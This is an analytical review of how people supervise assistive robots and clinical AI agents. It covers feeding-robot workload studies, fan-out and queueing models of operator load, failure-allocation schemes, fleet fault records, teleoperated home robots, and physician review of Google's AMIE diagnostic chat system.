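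In the simple task, participants had to visit the older person, exchange greetings and return. Average frustration, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.00 with steering and 1.47 with the autonomous mode. In the complex task, they had to check a door, a tap, a charger and the floor, and frustration was lower with steering (1.75) than with the autonomous mode (2.32). Ratings of physical demand and of participants' own performance followed the same pattern. The paper also reports a significant effect of this kind for mental demand, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2, not the stated 0.009.

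Twelve of the 20 participants switched from the autonomous mode to steering the robot themselves, three in the simple task and nine in the complex one. Some did not understand what the robot was doing, some had to free it when it was stuck between obstacles, and some feared a collision. The ratings for the autonomous mode therefore partly reflect the work of taking back control.

The autonomous mode changed participants' performance less than it changed how they felt. In the complex task, 10 participants completed every step by steering and 11 did so with the autonomous mode. Most participants missed an object on the floor that could have caused a fall. Eight noticed it while steering and nine with the autonomous mode. If autonomous driving freed any attention, participants did not use it to find the hazard. Participants were 29 years old on average and 18 came from the university, so working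 caregivers might behave differently.

Users care about more than workload. Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied users' preferences for autonomy in robot-assisted feeding in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020). Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, cite it as evidence that people with mobility impairments do not uniformly prefer more autonomy, and that their preferences depend on comfort, predictability and how well the robot's behaviour suits the situation. Padmanabha and colleagues cite it among several studies that link greater autonomy to a weaker feeling of control.

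In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024) asked 24 wheelchair users how much automation they wanted. All but one had limited or no arm and hand function. At a trade fair in Düsseldorf, the participants used a robot arm to move objects from a shelf to a basket. Such an arm can move in more directions than a joystick can control at once, so users normally have to switch between sets of movements. The study's system instead suggested a likely movement with an arrow shown in smart glasses. The user carried out the movement with head movements, a joystick or buttons, or moved on to another suggestion.

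All participants managed the task. On a scale from 0 for fully manual to 10 for fully automatic, their most common preference was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. They wanted to stay independent of technical devices, but agreed that some automation was helpful or even essential for them. They had just used a system about halfway between the extremes and had tried neither extreme in the study, so their answers may favour what they knew.

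The same participants said shared control was tiring, partly because they often could not tell what the arm would do if they followed an arrow, especially when the movement involved a rotation or a curve. A wrong choice made the rest of the task harder. Several wanted manual control as a fallback, which the study did not offer. People who already used a robot arm with an ordinary joystick found their experience hard to transfer. Shared control can thus save users many small movements but require them to predict what the robot will do.

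### Control without commands

Gupta and colleagues propose "implicit control" as a way to reduce work without making users feel that they have lost control. The robot acts by itself but adjusts to signals that people give anyway, such as chewing, turning the head or frowning. A human caregiver does much the same when waiting for someone to swallow.

*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to decide when a feeding robot should bring the next bite. The user wears glasses with a motion sensor, and a microphone against the throat picks up chewing and speech. A small neural network uses one second of data at a time to predict how many seconds remain until the next bite. The robot moves towards the mouth while the prediction is at or below a threshold, normally six seconds, and otherwise stops. The user can choose the threshold, and a higher one makes the robot more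 assertive.

The predictions were off by 2.8 seconds on average, only a little better than the 3.25-second error from always guessing the average time. The robot still worked well, probably because it kept checking and could stop halfway. Fifteen people without impairments, strapped into a wheelchair to limit their movement, compared it with two other methods. One brought a bite every 45 seconds, and the other waited until the diner turned to a camera and opened their mouth.

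When they ate alone, 13 of the 15 participants said that WAFFLE's bites came at the right time, compared with nine for the open-mouth method and none for the fixed interval. They felt about as much in control with WAFFLE as with the open-mouth method, even though WAFFLE doesn't let them explicitly command each bite as the open-mouth method does. They also reported less physical work with WAFFLE and, when they ate in conversation with a researcher, less mental work as well.

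WAFFLE did less well during conversation. Only eight of the 15 participants said that the bites came at the right time, the same number as for the fixed interval. One felt that the robot was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk".

Two people with motor impairments then tried WAFFLE at home, eating six bites alone and six in company. Both gave the highest rating for control when eating alone. One chose the least assertive setting and the other the most assertive, which suggests no single setting would suit everyone. The second participant, who has multiple sclerosis, preferred the robot's timing to that of caregivers, some of whom offered food while she was still chewing or talking. The home tests didn't compare WAFFLE with another method, so they can't show how much of this satisfaction came from the timing.

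In the earlier study, people opened their mouths as the fork approached, and the robot misread the movement and stopped. For the home tests, the researchers therefore had the robot complete its approach once the fork was within five centimetres of the mouth, whatever the wearable sensors detected. A user who began to cough then would have had to rely on the robot's other safety features.

In *Control Without Control*, Gupta and colleagues analysed people's comments about WAFFLE and CRAFTT, a feeding system that monitors the user's face for discomfort and adjusts its speed and distance from the mouth. All 11 participants who commented on workload said these systems reduced it. Of 30 responses about how the robot reacted, 24 described a feeling of control. People in the CRAFTT study did not know which robot was adapting to them, but many noticed the difference. One person reported "putting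 in all the effort" with the robot that did not adapt.

This evidence is skewed towards favourable comments because many of them answered a question about why people liked their preferred method. A single researcher sorted the comments for each system, and none of the 26 people in the CRAFTT study had an impairment. The analysis is more useful for explaining what users valued than for measuring how much work they saved.

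One WAFFLE user complained that the system sometimes failed to notice chewing, and Gupta and colleagues link such failures to extra monitoring. When the system misses a signal, the diner has to watch the fork during what would otherwise be an effortless meal. Users may also feel in control without being able to stop the robot quickly, because someone who has never needed a command may be slow to find the stop button when the sensors fail. Implicit signals can replace only some of LinUCB-QG's questions, since chewing can show when to bring a piece of banana but not how to pick it up.

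### Who does the work outside the laboratory

Workload ratings cover only the person who fills in the questionnaire. Nanavati and colleagues also counted how often researchers had to step in when six people with motor impairments used the team's robot to eat a meal on a university campus. The study's workload scores run from 0 to 100, and the typical score in other studies is 37.

| Diner | Bites eaten | Problems the diner solved | Researcher interventions | Workload | Usability grade |
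|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 15 | 8 | 1 | 17.5 | D |
| P2 | 24 | 2 | 10 | 29.2 | C |
| P3 | 31 | 7 | 7 | 38.3 | F |
| P4 | 30 | 22 | 3 | 20.0 | A+ |
| P5 | 23 | 5 | 1 | 19.2 | B+ |
| Jonathan Ko | 14 | 3 | 2 | 19.2 | A |

The diners solved 47 problems themselves, for example by repeating a failed attempt to pick up food or undoing a mistaken click. The researchers intervened 24 times. They moved the plate, straightened the fork in the gripper or restarted software. The six meals lasted almost five hours in total, so a researcher intervened about once every 12 minutes. (The paper's text gives the diners' share of solved problems as 16% for P1 and 88% for P2, but its counts imply that the two figures are swapped.)

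Five of the six workload scores are below the typical 37, but the diners had a support team. One researcher ate with each diner, another took notes, and a third watched the software, ready to stop it. Without that team, the diner or a caregiver would have had to deal with the other 24 problems, or the meal would have ended early.

The number of problems a person solves is a poor measure of how hard the meal feels. P4 solved 22, many of them caused by pop-up windows on his phone, yet he rated the workload at 20 and gave the system the best usability grade. P3 solved seven and gave the system the worst usability grade. He could already feed himself with another technique, so the robot was less useful to him.

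The robot can stop itself without waiting for the user to react. It does so if the force on the fork exceeds about the weight of a 100-gram object as the fork approaches the face, or if half a second passes without an all-clear from an automatic safety check. The user also has an emergency button. This leaves slower decisions to the user, who can pause the robot, choose its next action or steer it directly. Even so, a bite with the robot typically took between one minute and almost two and a half, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities.

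Nanavati and colleagues report how much the robot did alone during Ko's ten meals at home, not the total number of interventions. In six meals, it brought at least 80% of the bites to his mouth without help, and in five, it picked up at least 80% without help. Citing a study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, they treat 80% as the rate of successful pickups that users need for the robot to be practical.

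When the robot failed, Ko often found his own solution. Lamps and reflections confused its face detection, and he did not want the fork near his eyes. Steering the arm to his mouth took many commands, so he changed its waiting position. From there, one button press turned a single joint and brought the fork to his mouth. When reflections from his forehead caused false detections, he had a caregiver put a cap on his head. Being able to change the settings thus saved him more work than a choice between manual and automatic operation would have.

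He could watch television during a meal but could not work as he had hoped, because he could not dictate his text while chewing or read while watching the robot. He still found it "weirdly empowering" to feed himself, even at a third of the usual speed. People may accept a considerable workload when it replaces dependence on someone else, and a rule that only minimises workload would not account for this.

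A robot also changes the work of caregivers. An occupational therapist judged that Ko went from being dependent during meals to needing supervision, with a caregiver on standby. One caregiver did laundry while he ate. Another time she checked for dropped food, gave him a napkin and refilled his plate. During the study, researchers set up the robot and cut the food, jobs that would normally fall to a caregiver. Ko expected his caregivers to prefer feeding him themselves if the setup took too long, and he thought that reasonable. They already fed him when he was in a hurry.

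*Co-STAR* (2026) found even greater dependence on caregivers in a one-week home study of a robot that leads mental exercises for people with dementia. Ten missed sessions coincided with times when no caregiver was available. One participant, whose children seldom visited, completed no sessions. Relatives helped set up the robot, encouraged the person with dementia to take part and often answered with them. Couples generally kept to the programme better, but their sessions still depended on the partner's schedule and a working internet connection. The study recommends that such robots offer one mode for use alone and another for use with a caregiver, and show on screen whose turn it is.

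Few people have supervised a physically assistive research robot at home for several days. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that relatively few such systems have been tested in repeated home use, although many people use commercial wheelchair-mounted arms. Ko had his robot for five days and Evans had his for seven. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* describes a third deployment, in which two people used the feeding system FEAST for five days. All four users in these deployments had either worked with the researchers on the robots or had long experience of such studies. Their results show what a motivated user with technical support can manage. A household that buys a robot would also need to know how often it requires help from the user and the caregiver once the researchers have left.

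## Dividing supervisors among robots

In the home studies, each user supervised one robot. A hospital or a robot company would prefer one person to supervise many, because a full-time supervisor for every robot saves little labour. The number of robots one person can supervise depends on how long each robot can work without help, how long it takes to help one, and whether requests for help overlap.

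### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Their estimate is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again. If a robot works alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help, the operator can help five others like it in those ten minutes. One operator can therefore handle six robots, which is a fan-out of 10/2 + 1 = 6. A robot that someone steers all the time has a neglect time close to zero and a fan-out close to 1.

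Researchers still use the estimate to plan studies. *FleetScape* (2026) applies a version of it to drones, each of which needed attention about every 263 seconds. Planning a new route took the pilot 51 seconds and manual control 38 seconds, including 5 seconds to take in the situation. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded eight to twelve robots, and adds that sending a single command to several robots at once raises that number. This helps with a swarm, but much less in a hospital where each robot is stuck on a different task.

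Both times in the formula can change for the same robot. Slowing it down lengthens its neglect time but doesn't get more work done. Interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots, because it includes choosing which robot to help and understanding its situation, as well as planning a solution and giving the instruction. Olsen and Goodrich think understanding the situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else. If looking after six robots raises the interaction time from two minutes to three, the fan-out falls from 6 to 4.3. The burden measure for switching, described earlier, covers a similar overhead.

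Neglect time also depends on how far the operator trusts the robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can work alone from the time its operator thinks it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle, and the paper's own model predicts that the shortfall grows as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. If a robot can work alone for ten minutes but a nervous operator checks it after four, the fan-out in the original formula drops from 6 to 3. An operator who trusts the robot too much checks it too late and leaves it idle.

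### When calls queue

A fan-out of 6 is based on the assumption that each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. Five robots are then always working and none has to wait. Real failures come at irregular intervals, so the operator is sometimes idle and sometimes has three robots waiting.

A standard queueing model shows how much this matters. The table assumes one operator, help that takes two minutes on average, and times that vary randomly, following an exponential distribution.

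| Robots | Average time alone | Operator busy | Robots working, on average | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 min | 47% | 2.4 | 45 s |
| 6 | 10 min | 81% | 4.0 | 2 min 51 s |
| 10 | 10 min | 98% | 4.9 | 8 min 22 s |
| 6 | 5 min | 97% | 2.4 | 5 min 21 s |

With six robots, the operator is busy when about 70% of calls for help arrive, and the average wait is longer than the time the help takes. Adding four more robots raises the average number working by less than one, because the operator can restart only one robot every two minutes.

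In the last row, a distribution shift halves the time each robot can work alone. Six robots get no more done than three did before, and each call waits almost twice as long. A robot that has stopped halfway through lifting a patient cannot safely wait that long. Help that comes too late has the same effect as a missed error in the formula for uncorrected errors, so m rises as the queue grows, even if the operator's judgement is perfect.

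Low average use of an operator's time can therefore be misleading. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help a single robot needed while it practised four tasks. On the test-tube task, an operator intervened for 42 seconds in nearly 23 minutes. From such figures, the paper estimates that ten robots would take up 8.5% to 31% of one operator's time, depending on the task. By the same arithmetic, one operator working without a break could serve 32 test-tube robots. But the paper notes that these averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times", and it did not test ten robots.

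In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots in parallel as they moved objects in cluttered scenes. Twenty scenes took at most 25 minutes of the person's time, compared with 100 minutes when done one by one. The system waited an average of about 15 seconds for the person, and the robots succeeded slightly less often.

The order in which an operator answers calls matters too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) concludes that it is best to answer the most important question first if every answer takes the same time, only the human can supply it and the agents have no other work to do. The paper also models agents that keep searching for the answer while they wait and can withdraw the question if they find it. Olsen and Goodrich considered having software direct the operator to the robot in greatest need, but warned that a poor measure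 of need can be worse than attending to the robots in turn. If the measure is lack of progress, a robot with a broken wheel will stay at the top of the list even though the operator can do nothing for it.

### When many robots stop at once

The queueing model also makes the optimistic assumption that robots fail independently. If one change stops all six robots together, the average wait is five minutes and the last robot waits ten, even if the operator is free at the time. With ten robots, the last one waits 18 minutes.

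In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used one shared model to run 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, such as restocking shelves and making tea. When a person corrected one robot, the correction went into the training data for all of them, and average scores reached 95%. But robots that share a model also share its weaknesses. If a hospital pharmacy changes the packaging of a common medicine, every robot that fetches it may get stuck on the same morning. A faulty update would also reach all of them.

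*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) records 30 technical faults on 22 robots in a fleet of 96 that packed phones into boxes for most of a day. If faults that began within two minutes of each other are counted as one event, an event occurred every 22 minutes on average. In one event, a computer ran out of memory and four neighbouring robots stopped and did not return that day. The median computing or network fault lasted 15 minutes, and one hardware fault lasted 72 minutes.

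The fleet lost only 1.3% of its working time to faults, largely because the software restarted each failed robot separately while the others kept working. If every fault had stopped the whole fleet for ten minutes, the fleet would have completed an estimated 74% as many attempts as it did. The low loss is encouraging for a factory, where an idle robot only reduces output, but for a patient who depends on one particular robot, the 15 minutes matter more than the fleet's average.

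Faults were also a small part of the operators' work. After each attempt, an operator recorded success or failure and reset the scene. The fleet completed about 24 attempts a minute, so there were more than 500 of these routine jobs for every fault event. If each job had taken 30 seconds, the work would have kept twelve people busy, or one for every eight robots. On average, 65 of the 96 robots were working, and faults accounted for only about one of the 31 that were not.

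### How ARFA chooses an operator

When several people can help a robot, a person or a program has to decide who responds to each request. Genua and colleagues built ARFA (adaptive robotic failure allocation) for the nursing robot that collects medicines from shelves. For each failure, ARFA chooses between a remote operator at a screen and an on-site operator who wears augmented-reality glasses.

ARFA keeps an estimate of each operator's physical ability, cognitive ability and responsiveness, each as a range between 0 and 1. Every failure has matching requirements for physical effort, mental effort and urgency. For each requirement, an operator scores 1 if it is below their lower bound and 0 if it is above their upper bound, and the score falls linearly between the bounds. For example, with bounds of 0.4 and 0.8, a requirement of 0.7 gives a score of (0.8 − 0.7) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.25. The average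 of the three scores is the operator's capability for that failure.

All ranges start at 0 to 1, so the program begins with no information about any operator. After each failure, it compares its prediction with whether the operator finished within the time limit and adjusts the bounds. In one simulated run, the bounds settled after about 20 failures.

The program then calculates a value for each operator and sends the failure to the one with the highest:

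value = capability × (reward − load)

reward = urgency × (1 + speed) / (1 + urgency)

speed = 1 − average past resolution time / a fixed time threshold

An operator's load is their share of the time the team has spent on failures so far. The reward gives more weight to an operator's past speed when a failure is urgent, and the load keeps the program from always calling the fastest operator.

Suppose the threshold is 100 seconds and a failure has an urgency of 0.8. The on-site operator usually takes 30 seconds and has a capability of 1, while the remote operator takes 65 seconds and has a capability of 0.8. If each has done half of the work so far, their values are 0.26 and 0.08, so the on-site operator handles the failure. If the on-site operator has done 60% of the work, both values are about 0.16, but the remote operator's is slightly higher, so the remote operator handles it.

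As published, the formula can choose the wrong person when a failure is not urgent. Suppose a package is too big for the gripper and the urgency is only 0.2. The remote operator cannot lift anything, so one of their three scores is 0 and their capability, the average of the three, is 0.67. At this urgency, with the work evenly shared, the load is larger than the reward for both operators, so both values are negative. Multiplying a negative number by a lower capability brings it closer to zero, so the remote operator gets −0.18 and the on-site operator −0.22, and the program would choose the remote operator, who cannot do the job. Excluding anyone who scores 0 on a requirement would prevent this. When ARFA updates its estimates, it multiplies the three scores instead of averaging them, so in that step it correctly predicts failure if any score is 0.

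### Ten pairs and a Sudoku

Genua and colleagues tested ARFA with 20 people in pairs, with one person remote and one on site. After practising, the partners took turns handling failures for 20 minutes so that the program could learn what each person was good at. They then did two runs with ARFA and two with random assignment. Between calls, both people solved 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, which stood in for their other work.

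| | Random assignment | ARFA |
|---|---|---|
| Time the robot spent waiting for a failure to be resolved | 313 s | 258 s |
| Time to finish the whole task | 633 s | 572 s |
| Failures the team resolved within the time limit | 69% | 85% |
| The same, remote operator | 40.5% | 55% |
| The same, on-site operator | 99.2% | 100% |
| Gap between the two operators' recovery times | 132 s | 34 s |
| Sudokus solved per minute | 1.38 | 1.37 |

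The paper calls the figures in the first row the mean duration of failures, but they are probably totals for a run, because the time to finish the task fell by a similar amount.

ARFA clearly outperformed random assignment, which is a weak baseline. The success rates imply that random assignment sent about half of the failures to the remote operator, while ARFA sent about a third. If remote operators had succeeded no more often with ARFA than with random assignment, that change alone would have raised the team's success rate to about 80%. So roughly two-thirds of the improvement came from using the on-site operator more, and the rest from giving remote operators failures that suited them better.

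The on-site operator almost always succeeded, so it is unclear why the remote operator should get any calls. The study did not test sending every call to the on-site operator. In the paper's simulation, this rule would have scored 100%, compared with ARFA's 95%, because the simulated on-site operator took 10 to 50 seconds and the time limit was never below 50.

A rough estimate is possible for the real pairs. With random assignment, the total of 313 seconds and the gap of 132 suggest that the on-site operator spent about 90 seconds on half of the failures. Handling all of them would then have taken that operator about 180 seconds, well below ARFA's 258. However, the on-site operator would have spent about a third of the run on the robot, compared with about a fifth under ARFA. A hospital would want to learn from the study whether sparing that person is worth making the robot wait about 80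 seconds longer, and the answer depends on what else the person has to do.

The Sudoku result is weak evidence on this point, because a nurse drawing up an injection cannot stop and resume without consequence, as someone solving a small puzzle can. Genua and colleagues also measured workload only as time spent on failures, without asking participants how demanding the work was. The participants were 25 years old on average, and the failures came from a fixed list of five: an item the robot cannot detect, one behind another item, an expired medicine, a missed grasp and a package too large to grasp. Sorting failures is easy when the program has a list of every kind, but after a distribution shift a robot may be unable to identify what has gone wrong, let alone estimate how much physical or mental effort the repair will take.

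There was also only one robot for two people, so no two failures could compete for the same operator, whereas fan-out concerns several robots per person. With a larger fleet, ARFA's measure of load would need to change, because it counts all the time an operator has spent since the start but not whether the operator is currently helping another robot. The researchers plan to test larger teams and acknowledge that their model leaves out fatigue.

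### Two people for twelve robots

Some robotics groups divide the work by role instead of choosing an operator for each failure. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervise twelve robots during training. A floor operator walks among the robots, resets the scenes and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot needs help. A teleoperator sits at a virtual-reality station and takes over by remote control.

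Zhai and colleagues give practical reasons for the split. A good teleoperator takes weeks or even months to train, so they should not spend their time walking between robots and picking up objects. The floor operator needs less training and, from watching the robots all day, learns to tell when they are about to fail. A model trained on the floor operator's decisions can also request a takeover. With this arrangement, the robots reached success rates of 80% to 95% on four tasks.

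The ratio of six robots per person matches the fan-out example but doesn't confirm the formula, because the two people do different jobs and neither could look after six robots alone in the same way. The floor operator also monitors the robots live, which most plans for large fleets are meant to avoid.

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) replaces that watching with a failure detector. It compares the robot's run so far with each human demonstration of the task and raises an alarm if even the closest one is too different. The alarm adds a request for help to a queue, and the next free operator takes the oldest request. Because the queue ignores urgency, a care-home resident stuck halfway out of bed would have to wait behind an earlier request from a robot having trouble with a towel.

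The detector's accuracy averaged nearly 95% over four tasks. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs it did not flag. In a separate comparison on hanging a mug on a holder, it caught 78% of failures and raised false alarms in 18% of successful runs. Some alarms came late, and others came only because the robot was slow. When robots share an operator, a false alarm makes every robot behind it in the queue wait longer.

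Yu and colleagues tested the full system on three robots folding towels. The operator provided more than twice as many corrections as with one robot in the same amount of time, which is good for training but would mean a busier operator in a care service. In other tests, two rounds of further training cut the share of human intervention by 23 percentage points. Someone still had to reset the scene after a failure, such as when a robot knocked over a cup of marbles.

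Fleets can need less help over time, at least on tasks they repeat. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the phone-packing robots went from 25 failures in 120 test attempts to 2, on robots that had not contributed to the training. In an earlier stage, people had corrected the robots by remote control, and adding more robots had eventually stopped helping on two tasks and made a third worse. The paper suggests that people could not monitor and correct so many robots, though changes in the data may also have contributed. The later stage needed no corrections, only the labels and resets. The robots all worked at one site and repeated the same five tasks. Robots spread over 96 homes would have fewer repeated situations to learn from.

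### Operators behind home robots

Operator ratios and response times are much easier to find for robots in training than for robots in homes or for the remote staff behind hospital robots. The closest thing to a hospital figure comes from an earlier study by Genua and colleagues, who used it to set up their simulation. A remote operator needed 40 to 90 seconds to resolve a failure of the nursing robot, and someone on site needed 10 to 50 seconds.

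The best-known case among home robots is NEO, a humanoid from 1X. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported that NEO would cost $20,000, or $499 a month, reach its first American homes at the end of 2026, and rely on operators to steer it at first. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described NEO as already on sale but controlled by a person in a virtual-reality headset. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, praised its sensitive hands but wrote that it still needed reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores.

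The service is expensive while a person steers, because the fan-out is close to 1. If an operator costs $20 an hour, $499 a month pays for about 25 hours, or 50 minutes a day, and leaves nothing to cover the robot. A company can offer more hours only if the robot does most of its work alone or the operator's time is cheaper. Either way, the company has a financial reason to assign each operator as many homes as possible, which makes customers wait when the queues described above form.

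The operator also has to see into the home. Mielnik mentions doubts about users' privacy, and a July 2026 podcast episode, *$8K robot butler comes with hidden stranger*, pointed out that a home robot's fine print allows a person to look through its cameras. The concern is greater in care than in housework, because a robot that helps someone wash or dress films them undressed, and it may film visitors who never agreed to be filmed.

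How much an operator sees depends on the form of supervision. Live monitoring needs a constant video link, while a robot that calls for help needs to send video only during the call, which is two minutes in every twelve in the fan-out example. The detectors that trigger these calls affect privacy as well as safety, because each false alarm lets a stranger see into the home unnecessarily.

A home has no floor operator, so the user or a caregiver has to do any job that needs someone in the room, such as picking up a dropped cup. Someone who has a feeding robot because they cannot use their arms cannot do these jobs, so a caregiver has to stay nearby, however many operators the company employs.

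## How much physician time supervision takes

A remote operator can usually free a stuck robot in a minute or two and see at once whether it worked. A physician who checks a clinical agent may have to read a long conversation, a note and a treatment plan, even when nothing needs correcting. Under prior approval the physician must check the agent's work for every patient, so the agent saves the physician time only if checking the work is quicker than doing it.

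### An agent that takes the history and leaves the advice

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google system that interviews patients by text chat. The original version also gave them a diagnosis and a plan, which health systems generally reserve for licensed professionals. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"). It takes the patient's history, gives no individual medical advice, and drafts a note and a message for a physician to approve later.

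The work is divided among three programs, all based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. One, a dialogue agent, asks about the complaint and the patient's history until it can list possible diagnoses, then asks questions to distinguish between them. Finally, it summarises what it has recorded so that the patient can correct any mistakes.

A guardrail agent checks every message before the patient receives it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis of this particular patient or a recommendation, such as a drug, a test or a referral. It has at most three attempts per message, because the patient is waiting. When an actor asked whether the symptoms could mean cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

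The guardrail agent uses a written definition of medical advice and 11 labelled examples. Its labels matched the human labels on 96% of other messages from earlier AMIE chats, although the team had also used those chats to tune its instructions. People also disagree about what counts as medical advice. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns of conversation and agreed on about 80% of them.

After the chat, a third program writes a SOAP note, a standard medical note with four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (likely diagnoses) and plan. It writes the first two parts before attempting a diagnosis, and finishes with a plain-language message to the patient.

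The physician reviews all this on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which the team designed with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or requests a follow-up consultation. The transcript matters because a note can be wrong and still make sense. In one case g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely, and a physician who read only the note would have had no reason to object.

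The review can wait until the physician has time. Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, is supervised more tightly, because a general practitioner has to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. Vedadi and colleagues point out that such a service can grow only as fast as its supply of available clinicians.

### Forty percent less than a typed consultation

The study tested this arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 invented scenarios. They went through each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had conducted each interview, and 19 others rated the results.

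Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study, so the comparison was not randomized. The g-AMIE scenarios were newly written but covered conditions from that study. Both times also include typing. Most physicians talk to their patients, which is usually faster, so the saving over an ordinary visit could be smaller.

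If a full consultation takes 20 minutes, a review takes 12, so a physician can handle five patients an hour instead of three. But the reviewing physicians sent g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in only 93.3% of the scenarios. If the remaining 6.7% of patients need a full consultation after the review, the average rises to 13.3 minutes per patient and the time saved falls from 40% to a third.

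Physicians needed slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer. Seven of the reviewers later completed an adapted NASA-TLX and gave interviews. They found editing mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing at once. They also wanted g-AMIE's long paragraphs broken into bullet points.

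Although its notes take slightly longer to review, g-AMIE doesn't take more clinician time overall, because a clinician had to conduct the whole interview for each human note. A clinic that replaces a nurse practitioner's interview with g-AMIE saves the nurse practitioner's time and adds a little to the physician's.

### When editing makes a good note worse

The physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses less often than those of the human clinicians.

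| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message sent, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Editing improved the quality of the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

Editing improved the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 g-AMIE scenarios (6.7%), made it worse in 13 (21.7%) and made no difference in the other 43.

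The formula for uncorrected errors given earlier leaves out this kind of damage. It counts the agent's errors that a supervisor misses, but not the correct cases that a supervisor spoils. With e as the agent's error rate, m as the share of errors the reviewer misses and b as the share of correct cases the reviewer spoils, prior approval of every case leaves

errors after review = em + (1 − e)b

Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

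b < e(1 − m) / (1 − e)

If a reviewer misses 30% of errors and the agent errs in 15% of cases, review does more harm than good once the reviewer wrongly changes more than 12.4% of the agent's correct decisions. If the agent errs in only 5% of cases, that limit falls to 3.7%. A physician who misses 30% of errors and wrongly changes 5% of correct decisions would therefore help the weaker agent's patients overall but harm the stronger agent's.

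The table is consistent with this explanation, but also with regression towards the mean, which Vedadi and colleagues mention. A diagnosis that already has a high rating has more room to fall than to rise, whatever the editor does. Raters may also have scored some edits too low. Physicians often deleted g-AMIE's justification for its list of diagnoses to shorten the note, and a rater looking for a complete assessment might give the shorter note a lower score.

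The ratings of the diagnosis also don't reflect some of the physicians' contributions. Physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented or misreported, and their edits tended to improve the follow-up advice but made the recommended tests worse. The formula also gives all errors equal weight. Thirteen slightly worse lists of diagnoses could be acceptable if supervision also got one patient to hospital in time, but 60 scenarios are too few to show how often that happens.

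The physicians also did not have a fair chance to review well, because they had no training in the task and several wanted options that the screen did not offer, such as phoning the patient or ordering a test. Independent raters judged that the physician had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of the g-AMIE cases. Vedadi and colleagues stress that they designed the workflow around an AI system and that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study.

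Even with these reservations, the result suggests that a physician's edits can make an agent's output less safe, contrary to a common assumption. A clinic could limit the harm from such edits by asking reviewers to give a reason whenever they change a diagnosis, and by checking a sample of the changes as well as a sample of the agent's notes. Both measures would take more physician time.

### A physician in every chat

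In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) later tested AMIE with real patients at a large primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients which diagnoses were possible, as topics to raise with their clinician. The clinician received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

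A physician watched every chat live. The patient shared their screen over a video call, and the physician followed with camera and microphone off. The physician had to stop the chat if

- anyone seemed to be in immediate danger of harm
- the chat caused the patient significant distress
- the physician saw potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to end the session.

Afterwards the same physician talked to the patient to answer questions and correct any mistakes.

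The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats. They added remarks three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE after it described a past operation as being in the future. Counting these remarks as well as stops would give a rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointment. Reviewers who did not know whether AMIE or a clinician had written the diagnoses and plans rated AMIE's about as highly overall as the clinicians', but found its plans less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians had examined the patient and could read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat.

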